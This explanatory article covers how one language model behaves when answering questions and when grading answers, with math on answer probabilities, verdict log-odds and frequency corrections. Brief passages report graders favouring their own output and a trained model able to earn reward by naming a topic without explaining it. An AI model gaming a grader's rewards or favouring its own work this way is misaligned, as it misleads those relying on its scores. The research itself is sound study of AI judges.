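# How the same language model behaves when it answers questions and when it grades answers

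## The answering role and the grading role

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word, or fragment of a word, is to follow a given text. People use these models to answer questions and also to grade answers, for example by marking an essay, checking a piece of code or picking the better of two replies. Researchers call the grading use "LLM-as-a-judge". The same network, with the same weights (the numbers set by training), can do both jobs, but its grades can contradict its answers. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 and then replied "False" to "7+8=15".

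A model is in the answering role when its prompt contains a question and it produces a free-form answer. It is in the grading role when its prompt contains a question and an answer, and it returns a verdict or a score. Research papers use various names for these roles, such as generator and validator, or speaker and listener. The answer in the grading prompt is called the candidate answer, whoever wrote it. The rubric is the set of written criteria and score levels that the prompt provides for grading.

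### How fixed weights give two behaviours

The network reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given its weights θ and a context, it returns a probability for each possible next token. The context is every token so far, including the instructions, the question, any earlier conversation and whatever the model has already written. To produce an answer, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again.

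A prompt template is a frame of fixed wording around the question. Write $T_A$ for an answering template and $T_G$ for a grading template. The two functions are then:

$$p(y \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta\big(y_t \mid T_A(q),\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

$$p(s \mid q, y, r) = p_\theta\big(s \mid T_G(q, y, r)\big)$$

Here q is the question, y is an answer n tokens long, r is the rubric, and s is a one-token grade such as "Yes" or "7". The answer probability, p(y | q), is how likely the model is to give exactly the answer y when it sees only the question. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines grading similarly, as what the model's probability function generates from an input combined with a context. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the generator and validator as one model under different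 prompts.

The weights θ are identical in both lines. Only the input text differs, and a fixed function can return different outputs for different inputs. Nothing in the computation compares the two results. Probability theory requires the probabilities of all continuations of a single context to sum to one, but it doesn't constrain how the probability of "15" after one text relates to the probability of "True" after another. If the two agree, it is because training happened to shape the weights that way. Rodriguez and colleagues state that a language model has no internally consistent belief about which answers are right, and that even if it had one, a given prompt might not bring it out.

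### One question, two prompts

A physics question shows what changes. It comes, reworded, from the data of Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The answering prompt is just the question:

> In an ideal gas the mean free path is 7.90 × 10⁻⁸ cm and the most probable molecular speed is 4.20 × 10⁴ cm/s. How long, on average, does a molecule travel between collisions?

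A grading prompt for the same question might read:

> Below are a question, an answer and one criterion. Decide whether the answer meets the criterion. Reply Yes or No.
>
> Question: [the same text]
>
> Answer: Divide the mean free path by the speed: 7.90 × 10⁻⁸ / 4.20 × 10⁴ ≈ 1.88 × 10⁻¹² seconds.
>
> Criterion: The answer converts the most probable speed to the average speed before dividing.
>
> Verdict:

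The right verdict is No, because the average speed is about 1.13 times the most probable speed, so the time should be near 1.67 × 10⁻¹² seconds. In Xie and colleagues' data, GPT-4o, as the grader, failed the candidate answer on this criterion, passed it on the other six, and gave it a weighted score of 0.773.

A model that writes 1.88 × 10⁻¹² in the answering role may still reject that answer in the grading role, because the criterion mentions the conversion that the answer skipped. If the model were asked only "Is this answer correct?", it would have to notice the missing conversion unaided. So a model's rejection of its own answer does not necessarily mean that it knew better when it answered, since the grading prompt may have contained information that the model lacked.

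The prompts differ in several ways besides the rubric. The instruction, for example, often sets how strict the model should be. Rodriguez and colleagues tested models on IFEval, a benchmark of writing tasks with checkable constraints. Their answering prompt contained only the task, while their grading prompt told the model to reject a response for any violation and to output NO when uncertain. For Python problems, they asked only whether the solution was correct. For category membership (is a dog a kind of animal?), they put four worked examples before the question. A borderline answer could pass under one of these wordings and fail under another.

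In the grading role, the model doesn't have to find the candidate answer y, because y is already in the context and every later computation depends on it. This can make grading easier than answering. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, use the example of a question about the age of the current king of France. Recognising that "There is no king of France" challenges the question is fairly simple, but to produce that reply, a speaker must detect the false assumption, decide to challenge it and then word the correction. However, having a candidate answer in the context can also bias the verdict in its favour.

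Graders often get extra material as well. In the training set-up of *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the answering model sees only the question, while the grader sees the question, a source passage, the answer and the rubric. The designers chose this so that the grader could check things the answering model must learn to produce without help. In *SanSi* (2026), the grader sees the reference answers but not the paragraphs that go with the question. When the two roles see different information, comparing them measures the effect of that information as well as the effect of the role.

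The two roles also differ in their permitted outputs. An answer can be any string, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Twenty tokens at 90% each give an answer probability of about 12%. A verdict has two permitted values, Yes and No, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that most of the probability falls on them, though they had to add up variants such as "yes" and "YES".

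The position of a candidate answer in the conversation matters because chat models receive text in turns marked as the user's or the assistant's. The same answer, word for word, can appear in a user's message or as the assistant's own earlier output.

The last difference is room to reason. A grader may have to reply at once, or it may write a critique z first, as *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) describes the common practice. In the second case the probability of a score becomes a sum over all the critiques the model might have written:

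$$p(s \mid q, y, r) = \sum_z p(z \mid q, y, r)\; p(s \mid q, y, r, z)$$

In practice, a grader writes one critique and bases its score on it. With the same prompt and weights, it could sample a different critique and give a different score. A model answering a question may also reason first, or it may answer directly. A comparison that allows reasoning in only one role therefore mixes the effect of the role with the effect of reasoning.

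### Ways of taking a grade

Some graders score one answer at a time (pointwise grading), and others see two answers and pick the better one (pairwise grading). Pairwise grading is another function, p(A is better | q, $y_A$, $y_B$, r), and it can return a winner even when the separate scores hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models grade 29 pairs of good answers 50 times in each format. The mean gap between the two answers' pointwise scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. Neither gap was statistically significant, but both models still picked winners in pairwise grading.

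The better format depends on the purpose. Gu and colleagues cite work in which pairwise verdicts matched human judgments more closely than scores did. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added distracting features to answers, choosing ones that graders tend to favour. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. These findings are compatible because the first concerns agreement with people and the second concerns resistance to manipulation. Only the pointwise format assesses whether a particular answer is right, so it is the more natural counterpart to the answering role.

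A grade can also come out of the network in two ways. The model can write it, or a program can read the probabilities at the position where the grade would go. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, define the second kind for Yes/No verdicts as

$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{\text{total probability of the Yes tokens}}{\text{total probability of the Yes tokens and the No tokens}}$$

Many papers instead use the log-odds of the verdict, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Yes" to the probability of "No". It is zero when the two are equally likely and positive when "Yes" is more likely. If the program always picks the more likely token, a written verdict shows only the sign of the log-odds, not their size.

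Numerical scores lose information in the same way, *TrustJudge* (2025) argues. Suppose a grader puts 55% on a score of 4 and 45% on 5 for one answer, and 55% on 4 and 45% on 3 for another. It gives both answers a 4, although the probability-weighted means are 4.45 and 3.55. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the mean was more accurate than the single most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. With the mean as the score, graders in the same experiments did better in 30 of 40 cases when they did not reason before scoring.

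Whether a grade is taken from a model's written verdict or from its token probabilities can affect the result more than other factors do. Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, grade science answers criterion by criterion, and used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. Written verdicts scored 0.496 on macro-F1, which weights the Yes and No classes equally, and token probabilities scored 0.738. The two methods used somewhat different prompts, so the wording may account for part of the gap. Still, anyone who reports that a model "cannot grade" should say which method they used.

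The source of the candidate answer also matters. In own-answer grading, which the literature calls on-policy, the model grades text it has just produced. Other-answer grading, or off-policy grading, uses text from another model, a person or a fixed dataset. Rodriguez and colleagues drew many of their candidates from other models to test rankings of answers that the model under study would rarely give. Their results are evidence about whether a model's two probability functions match, but much weaker evidence about how it grades its own answers.

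### Accuracy, agreement and repeatability

Three claims about a model that both answers and grades need separate evidence: that it is more accurate in one role than in the other, that its grades agree with its own answers, and that it gives the same answer the same grade each time. Discussions of "inconsistent" models tend to conflate these claims.

A model can be equally accurate at answering and grading and still reject many of its own answers. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and then grades all 100 answers. If it approves everything, 70 of its verdicts are correct and it agrees with itself 100% of the time. If it instead approves 40 of the right answers and rejects the other 60 answers (30 right and 30 wrong), 70 of its verdicts are still correct, but it agrees with only 40% of its answers.

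A grader that approves everything makes consistency hard to measure, so Li and colleagues designed their tests to account for this. In some tasks, they asked the model for a deliberately wrong answer half the time, so a consistent grader would have to label those answers "False". In others, they had the grader choose between A and B and shuffled the order.

Sieker and Zarrieß gave models the same items in both roles and reported accuracy in each role separately. They also calculated how often a model answered an item correctly when it had judged that item correctly, and subtracted how often it did so when it had judged the item incorrectly. A difference near zero means that success at judging an item does not predict success at answering it. Many of their 14 models judged more accurately than they answered, and correct judgments did not reliably predict correct answers.

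A grader can change its verdict when it judges the same answers again. Yagubyan measured this with a flip rate, the share of repeated trials that depart from the majority verdict. It averaged 13.6% for pairwise choices and reached 56% on one question. The graders were small, older models run at a high sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens), and the pairs were deliberately close, so the figure is more like a stress-test result than a typical rate. In *SanSi*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded 500 question-and-answer pairs a second time, with a reworded instruction and the answer placed before the question, and gave the same label in 97.4% of them.

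High repeatability is little evidence that the grades are right. A grader that always prefers whichever answer comes first would repeat itself perfectly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders and found a similar pattern in two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both had test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) similarly concludes that averaging repeated scores in essay marking "sharpens a biased estimate".

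A model can also be consistently wrong when it answers questions. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several variants, with changes such as paraphrases, shuffled options and added distractions. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In over three quarters of those, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

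### Where one model holds both roles

In benchmarks, the most visible case, a model under test may also be the grader or be closely related to it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that graders' leniency toward their own output can significantly skew scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, even though it breaks each grade into written criteria. A leaderboard that uses such a grader therefore ranks models partly by how much the grader favours them. The bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

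Software agents grade their own work as they do it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that write a change and then review it, and the review may decide whether the change goes through. Gulati and Wunder study a similar check on ordinary answers, in which low-scoring answers go to a human or back for more computation and the rest go to the user. Approving a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one, because the bad answer reaches the user with no further check, while the rejection only wastes a little time.

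Training turns grades into rewards, usually by a formula given in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), in which an answer's reward is the weighted sum of its scores on each criterion. The grader may be a separate model or, in some schemes, the model under training. Either way, the answering role learns to produce whatever the grading role rewards. In an example from Xie and colleagues, one criterion required an answer about energy in stars to explain that fusion converts mass into energy. The candidate answer said only that hydrogen turns into helium by nuclear fusion, but Qwen3-1.7B's written verdict passed it. Across 4,518 such decisions, its written verdicts wrongly passed a criterion 33.7% of the time and wrongly failed one 4.2% of the time, again by GPT-4o's judgment. A model trained on those verdicts could get much of its reward by mentioning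 the right topic without giving the explanation.

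## How answer probabilities and grades should be related

A model asked for an example of a noble gas will usually name helium, neon or argon. It will almost never name oganesson, a synthetic element that people rarely mention, though oganesson is just as correct. Rodriguez and colleagues use this question to show why a model's most likely answers need not get its highest grades. The question has seven right answers, plus variants such as "He" for "Helium". A perfect grader would give each of them a probability of Yes near 1, but a model answering the question can't, because the probabilities of all possible answers have to sum to 1. Even an equal split would give each gas only about 14%.

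Researchers disagree about how an ideal answerer should divide its probability among possible answers. Some favour an even spread over the right answers, and others want each answer to appear about as often as it does in ordinary text. The grades should be the same under either view. A mismatch between answer probabilities and grades is therefore not enough to show that a model contradicts itself. One also has to know how the two would be related in a model with consistent beliefs.

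### From beliefs to answers and grades

Rodriguez and colleagues derive the relation between answer probabilities and grades for an idealised agent that answers and grades from the same beliefs. Take a question q and a finite list of possible answers, each either right or wrong. A marking v labels every answer in the list, with $v_y = 1$ if it marks answer y as right and $v_y = 0$ if it marks y as wrong. For the noble-gas question, the true marking has a 1 beside every spelling of the seven gases and a 0 beside everything else. The agent may be unsure which marking is true, so its beliefs form a probability distribution over markings, p(v | q).

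The agent's grade for y, or its validity, is the total probability of the markings in which y is right:

$$p_V(y) = \sum_{v:\,v_y=1} p(v \mid q)$$

Answering also depends on habits of speech. Write π(y | v) for how often the agent would say y if it were certain that v was the true marking. These habits cover the choice between different right answers (helium or xenon) and the choice between wordings (helium or He). Rodriguez and colleagues impose one condition, the support constraint: π(y | v) is zero whenever $v_y = 0$. In other words, the agent never says anything that is wrong according to the marking it is speaking from. The condition comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quality, which tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false. The answer probability is then

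$$p_G(y) = \sum_{v:\,v_y=1} p(v \mid q)\,\pi(y \mid v)$$

Both sums run over the same markings, but the second multiplies each term by a habit. Dividing the second by the first gives the average habit h(y), which is how often the agent says y given that y is right. So

$$p_G(y) = p_V(y)\,h(y)$$

For helium, h is fairly large, and for oganesson it is tiny. Because h can never exceed 1, the answer probability can never exceed the validity. A coherent agent can therefore approve an answer that it would almost never give, but it can't give an answer 90% of the time while putting the chance that the answer is right at 30%.

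To remove the habit from the equation, Rodriguez and colleagues consider what happens when someone asks the agent for a wrong answer. The agent now has habits π′(y | v), with the reverse constraint that it never offers an answer it believes to be right. Let $p_W(y)$ be the probability that it says y in response to this request, and let h′(y) be the average habit over the markings in which y is wrong. The same division gives

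$$p_W(y) = \big(1 - p_V(y)\big)\,h'(y)$$

Solving the last two equations for $p_V$ and $1 - p_V$ and taking their ratio gives the theorem, which holds whenever the validity is strictly between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_W(y)} \times r(y), \qquad r(y) = \frac{h'(y)}{h(y)}$$

The left side is the odds that y is valid, and its logarithm corresponds to the log-odds of a Yes verdict. The right side is the probability of y as a right answer divided by its probability as a wrong answer, times a correction r. If y is a common expression, the agent will tend to say it often under either request, so h and h′ should rise and fall together. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore take r to be about 1 and drop it.

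### Three answers and two beliefs

An invented example with three possible answers illustrates the theorem. The question, which Rodriguez and colleagues also use, is what to call it when blood flow to the heart is suddenly blocked. The agent assigns probability 0.8 to A (heart attack) and B (myocardial infarction) both being right, and 0.2 to only C (cardiac arrest) being right. When A and B are both right, it says A 95% of the time.

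The answer probability of A is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, that of B is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and that of C is 0.2. If someone asks for a wrong answer, the agent can only give C under the first belief, so C gets 0.8. Under the second belief, it chooses between A and B in its usual proportions, so A gets 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and B gets 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

| Answer | Probability as a right answer | Probability as a wrong answer | Ratio | Validity | Validity odds |
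|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, heart attack | 0.76 | 0.19 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| B, myocardial infarction | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| C, cardiac arrest | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

The agent is five times as likely to answer C ("cardiac arrest") as B ("myocardial infarction"), but B is four times as likely as C to be right. It is therefore consistent for the agent to answer C more often and still grade B far higher. The agent's habits are the same under both requests, so r equals 1 and the ratio gives the exact validity odds.

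### Competition between wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem with B in *Surface Form Competition*, years before the theorem. They studied multiple-choice tests in which a program picks the option with the highest answer probability. In one question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so "bathtub" takes up much of the probability for the right idea even though it isn't on the list. A common but wrong option such as "puddle" can then have the highest probability of those listed. GPT-3 also gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the right option was written as "U.S. of A.".

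Holtzman and colleagues' remedy was to divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral stub, such as "the answer is:". An option then scores well if the question makes it much more likely than usual, even if it is rare. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. On ARC Easy, another set of science questions, it fell from 73.5% to 63.3%. They noticed that many right answers in ARC Easy were stock phrases. When common phrasing is a sign of a right answer, dividing by the option's usual probability removes useful evidence.

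They also tried to remove the competition altogether by reversing the questions. They measured how likely "the bar closed" is after "It was 3 AM so", rather than how likely "it was 3 AM" is after "The bar closed because". This makes the scored string the same for every option. Changing 3 AM to 3:30 AM lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original direction and left it at about −12 in the reversed one. But reversing the questions improved the accuracy of plain probability scoring in only four of eight model sizes. It made no difference in one and reduced accuracy in three, including the two largest. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the reversed sentences are less natural.

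In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) calculated an upper limit on how many predictions competition could change. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, so "whirlpool bath" would still win even if all of the remainder belonged to synonyms of "puddle". When they listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the predictions of instruction-tuned models. In that setting, dividing by frequency generally made those models less accurate.

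This bound also explains why wording matters much less when the model grades answers than when it writes them. A program can add up the probabilities of the few variants of Yes and No, but nobody can list every way of expressing a correct answer, so the probability of any single string understates the total probability the model gives to the answer it expresses.

Different right answers compete for probability, just as different wordings do. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compares 539 questions that have one right answer with matched versions that have several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." It measures how well a confidence score picks out the answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. Averaged over five models, plain answer probability scored 0.580 on the single-answer versions and 0.417 on the others, as the theorem would suggest.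 But the score dropped most, from 0.611 to 0.262, for a method that has the model state its confidence. A coherent agent's belief that its answer is right shouldn't weaken merely because other answers are right too. Stated confidence is a different measurement from the log-odds of a verdict, but the result shows that we shouldn't assume competition between answers has no effect on what a model reports about them.

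### Asking for a judgement and measuring a probability

A version of this problem arises when linguists test what language models have learned about grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two methods. One is to check directly whether a model gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The other is to prompt the model with the question of whether a sentence is a good sentence of English, then compare the probabilities it gives to Yes and No.

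Hu and Levy used four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two last words, judging one sentence, and picking the better of two sentences. The six models, from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, were small or early by today's standards. Direct probabilities nearly always did at least as well as the prompted judgements, and the two methods agreed less as the task and the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar doesn't prove that it lacks the grammar, since it also has to understand the question and report on the sentence. These extra demands could also cause a model to grade an answer wrongly.

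Factual questions have given the opposite result. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three open models. The study scored every answer by its answer probability and by the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The grading score ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than the answer probability did in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact.

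The results probably differ because the studies compared different things. Hu and Levy's sentence pairs differ by about one word, so message frequency largely cancels out. Gekhman and colleagues' candidates range from famous names to obscure ones, so frequency distorts the answer probabilities. The newer models are also better at answering questions about a text.

*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on grammar, supports this explanation. It treats a sentence's probability as depending on both how likely someone is to express that message and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. "He went to the store herself" is ungrammatical, but it may still be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people say "he" far more often than "Cordelia". Across several English datasets, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B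 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of matched pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, no score had an AUROC above 0.75. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The pooled scores included four adjusted ones, one of which subtracts the frequency of each token, so matching the candidates helped more than correcting the scores afterwards.

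### Correlating log-odds

The earlier standard for comparing the two roles made no allowance for frequency. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, computed two numbers for each pair of a question and a candidate answer. One was the log-odds of the verdict. The other was the log-odds of the answer,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where p is the probability of the answer's first token after the question. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two over all questions and candidates together. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall in step along a straight line.

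For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the correlation between answer probabilities and grades was 0.764 on category membership and 0.584 on finding synonyms in context. Among correct answers only, it was 0.548 and 0.328. It was lower still on trivia questions, at 0.194, and on guessing the last word of a passage, at 0.061, where all the candidates were correct.

*RankAlign* presents these low figures as evidence of a large generator-validator gap, but a coherent agent can also score low on this measure. In the example with heart attack, myocardial infarction and cardiac arrest, the log-odds of the answers are about 1.15, −3.18 and −1.39, and the log-odds of the verdicts are 1.39, 1.39 and −1.39. Their correlation is only 0.10. Replacing the log-odds of the answers with the logarithm of the ratio in the table raises the correlation to exactly 1. The 2025 paper also says that a consistent grader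 should not be more confident than the answerer. By the theorem, the grader should be at least as confident as the answerer, because validity is always at least as high as answer probability.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemma-2-2B answers Yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, although "mammal" is a rather unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". These results need not conflict, because "dog" is a more natural continuation. The reverse example is more worrying, because "fruit" is the most likely next token after "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answers No when asked whether olives are fruit. Even this is a contradiction only if the probability of "fruit" exceeds the probability of Yes, which being the most likely token doesn't guarantee.

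Other features of the measure add to the apparent gap. It pools questions that have one natural answer, where a right answer can have a probability near 1, with questions that have dozens, where each gets a few per cent, although the grades should be high in both cases. Using only the first token gives "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" the same answer score. If all the candidates are correct, a good grader gives them nearly equal grades, so there is little variation for the answer probabilities to correlate with. On the last-word task, Gemma-2-2B approved 90.8% of the correct words and had 99.3% of them among its top 100 guesses, even though the correlation between its answer probabilities and grades was 0.061.

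The measure can also overstate how well a model's answer probabilities and grades agree. If many wrong candidates are absurd, the model will score them low in both roles, and that alone raises the pooled correlation. *RankAlign* separates correct from incorrect candidates for this reason.

### Correcting for frequency at test time

In 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues derived two corrected scores from the theorem, both of which require access to a model's probabilities but no training. One subtracts the answer's log-probability when the model is asked for a wrong answer. The other subtracts the answer's log-probability with no question before it, much as Holtzman and colleagues did. They calculated AUROC and correlation separately for each question and averaged the results, which avoids the problem of pooling.

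| Task | Score | AUROC | Correlation with verdict log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | Raw | 0.575 | 0.163 |
| | Minus wrong-answer probability | 0.645 | 0.253 |
| | Minus no-question probability | 0.810 | 0.440 |
| HumanEval (Python problems) | Raw | 0.657 | 0.341 |
| | Minus wrong-answer probability | 0.711 | 0.385 |
| | Minus no-question probability | 0.729 | 0.224 |
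| Category members | Raw | 0.669 | 0.315 |
| | Minus wrong-answer probability | 0.812 | 0.480 |
| | Minus no-question probability | 0.777 | 0.500 |

The tests used Gemma-2-9b-it for IFEval and category members, and the larger Gemma-4-31b-it for HumanEval. One IFEval task asks for an email about a pair of boots with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The raw scores were higher for short, generic emails without the required placeholders, and their AUROC was 0.431, worse than guessing. Subtracting the probability the model gave each email when it was not shown the question raised the AUROC to 0.853 and the correlation with the verdicts from −0.24 to 0.64. Much of the apparent disagreement between answering and grading therefore came from the model giving higher probability to short, ordinary text.

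Some of the improvement may be due to length alone, because subtracting another log-probability of the same string cancels most of the penalty on long answers. Rodriguez and colleagues don't compare their corrections with the average log-probability per token, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement comes from correcting for length and how much from correcting for frequency. On HumanEval, they also put the variable names in all the correct solutions in capitals, to test answers that are right but unlikely. This makes the correct solutions artificially unusual, so the gain there may be larger than on ordinary code.

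Rodriguez and colleagues write that both corrections improve both measures on every task, but their table shows one exception. The HumanEval correlation falls from 0.341 to 0.224 when they subtract the no-question probability, although AUROC rises. A correction can therefore make answer probabilities better at telling working code from broken code while making them agree less with the model's own verdicts. Even the highest correlation in the table is only 0.5, so unless the corrections are poor, frequency explains at most part of the gap between answer probabilities and grades.

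### Where the assumptions may fail

Whether they are poor depends largely on r, which Rodriguez and colleagues say is intractable to estimate even in simple cases. There is reason to doubt that r is near 1. Suppose exactly one of four answers is right, and an agent gives A a 40% chance and the others 20% each. When asked for a wrong answer, it picks each of the three wrong ones with equal probability, so it gives A with probability 0.2. The odds that A is right are 0.4 to 0.6, but the ratio of the agent's two probabilities for A is 0.4/0.2 = 2, which would make A probably right. Here r is 1/3, because wrong answers outnumber right ones and each gets a smaller share of the probability. Most real questions have far more wrong answers than right ones.

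This error is harmless for some purposes. In the example, r is 1/3 for every answer, so the ranking and any correlation calculated within the question are still correct. The error causes problems when r varies between answers. In the heart-attack example, this happens if the agent, when asked for a wrong answer and believing C is right, chooses evenly between A and B instead of preferring A. The probabilities of A, B and C as wrong answers become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and their ratios become 7.6, 0.4 and 0.25. The validity odds of B are still 4, but its ratio of 0.4 now makes it look more likely wrong than right.

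Asking the model for a wrong answer is also a weak point in practice. Developers train models to give good answers, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities after a request for bad ones may be a poor proxy, especially in small models. Their results are consistent with that concern. The wrong-answer correction gave a better AUROC than the no-question correction on category members, where naming something that isn't a fruit is easy. It helped much less than the no-question correction on IFEval, perhaps because an email can break its instructions in so many ways. The paper includes its answering and grading prompts but not its wrong-answer prompt, which makes the wrong-answer correction hard to check.

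The theorem also requires every answer to be simply right or wrong. IFEval, with its strict grading prompt, comes close to meeting this requirement, but category membership does not. The test items include a table and a lamp as examples of furniture, and Rodriguez and colleagues had to choose a cutoff beyond which an item no longer counted as a member. A probability of 0.8 on Yes could mean that the model is 80% sure the answer is right, or that it treats the answer as mostly right. The theorem covers only the first meaning. An answer like the one in the physics example, which passed six of seven criteria, has no single validity that the odds could describe.

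Finally, the grades may not come from any coherent set of beliefs. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. "BMW" had an answer probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. When the model graded these answers, it gave "True" a probability of 0.941 for BMW and 0.926 for Volvo. Each grade is higher than the matching answer probability, as the theorem requires. But only one company is right, so the probabilities that each answer is right can't sum to more than 1, and the grades sum to 1.867. Because the grades contradict each other, no correction to the answer probabilities could make them agree with both.

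## Comparing answers and grades on the same questions

Many AI researchers expect a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike describes a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His example is a large code base, where confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is much easier than finding it. If the principle holds for language models, a model's own grades could help improve its answers. Researchers have tested it by having one model answer a set of questions and grade answers to the same questions. Their results conflict, partly because answering scores and grading scores are hard to compare.

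### Where checking is easier

A Sudoku is easier to check than to solve, because solving it means trying many digits, while checking only requires reading each row, column and box. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* contrasts this with tasks where checking is no easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

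*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference in difficulty between answering and checking to search. Anyone who can check answers can also find one by testing candidates one by one, so checking is easier only to the extent that this search is difficult. Computer scientists don't know whether there is always a shortcut, a question called the P versus NP problem. Most expect that there isn't always one, which lends some support to the idea that checking is easier in general, although NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

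For other problems, grading can be harder than answering. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. A client who asks for such a program could avoid this difficulty by accepting only programs that obviously stop. A grader that has to judge every candidate answer correctly can't reject a program just because it is unclear whether it stops.

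Answering a trivia question doesn't require a search, as solving a Sudoku does. Suppose a model has to grade "Walter" as Bruce Willis's real first name. Nothing in the question allows it to test the name, so it must either recall the right name and compare, which amounts to answering the question again, or recognise the pairing as familiar. People can often recognise a name they can't recall, so grading may still be easier than answering, but for a different reason than in Sudoku. An answer key removes most of the work because the grader only has to compare two texts.

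A model that is grading a mathematical proof can start solving the problem itself. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on grading machine-written olympiad proofs that human experts had already marked. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, reached 76.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.7%, a modest gap given how much better large models are at solving such problems. The small models erred mainly by accepting flawed proofs. In one example, the grader repeated the proof's faulty step and approved it. In another, it supplied a missing argument itself and then passed the proof as complete, so some ability to solve the problem led to a wrong grade. One remedy was to prompt the grader to repair the proof and then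 reject it if the repair was substantial.

### Early comparisons, 2023 and 2024

Li and colleagues, who reported ChatGPT's "False" for 7+8=15, measured how often a model's answers and grades agree. They used six tasks:

- addition and subtraction
- changing one number in an equation to reach a new total
- trivia questions
- harmless replies to harmful questions
- writing in keeping with an assigned persona
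- rewriting a sentence in a given style

In June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 79.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Both figures are averages over five tasks because Li and colleagues left out the harmful questions for these models. GPT-4's rate ranged from 52.0% on the persona task to 95.3% on trivia.

A consistency rate doesn't show whether the model erred in answering or in grading. In the paper's example of the persona task, the model must write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate of gun control, and it writes that the right to bear arms is critical. As the grader, it then attributes this text to an advocate for the Second Amendment. The grade is reasonable, but the answer and grade count as inconsistent because the answer ignored the persona. GPT-4's consistency rate of 52.0% may therefore reflect errors in its writing more than in its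 grading.

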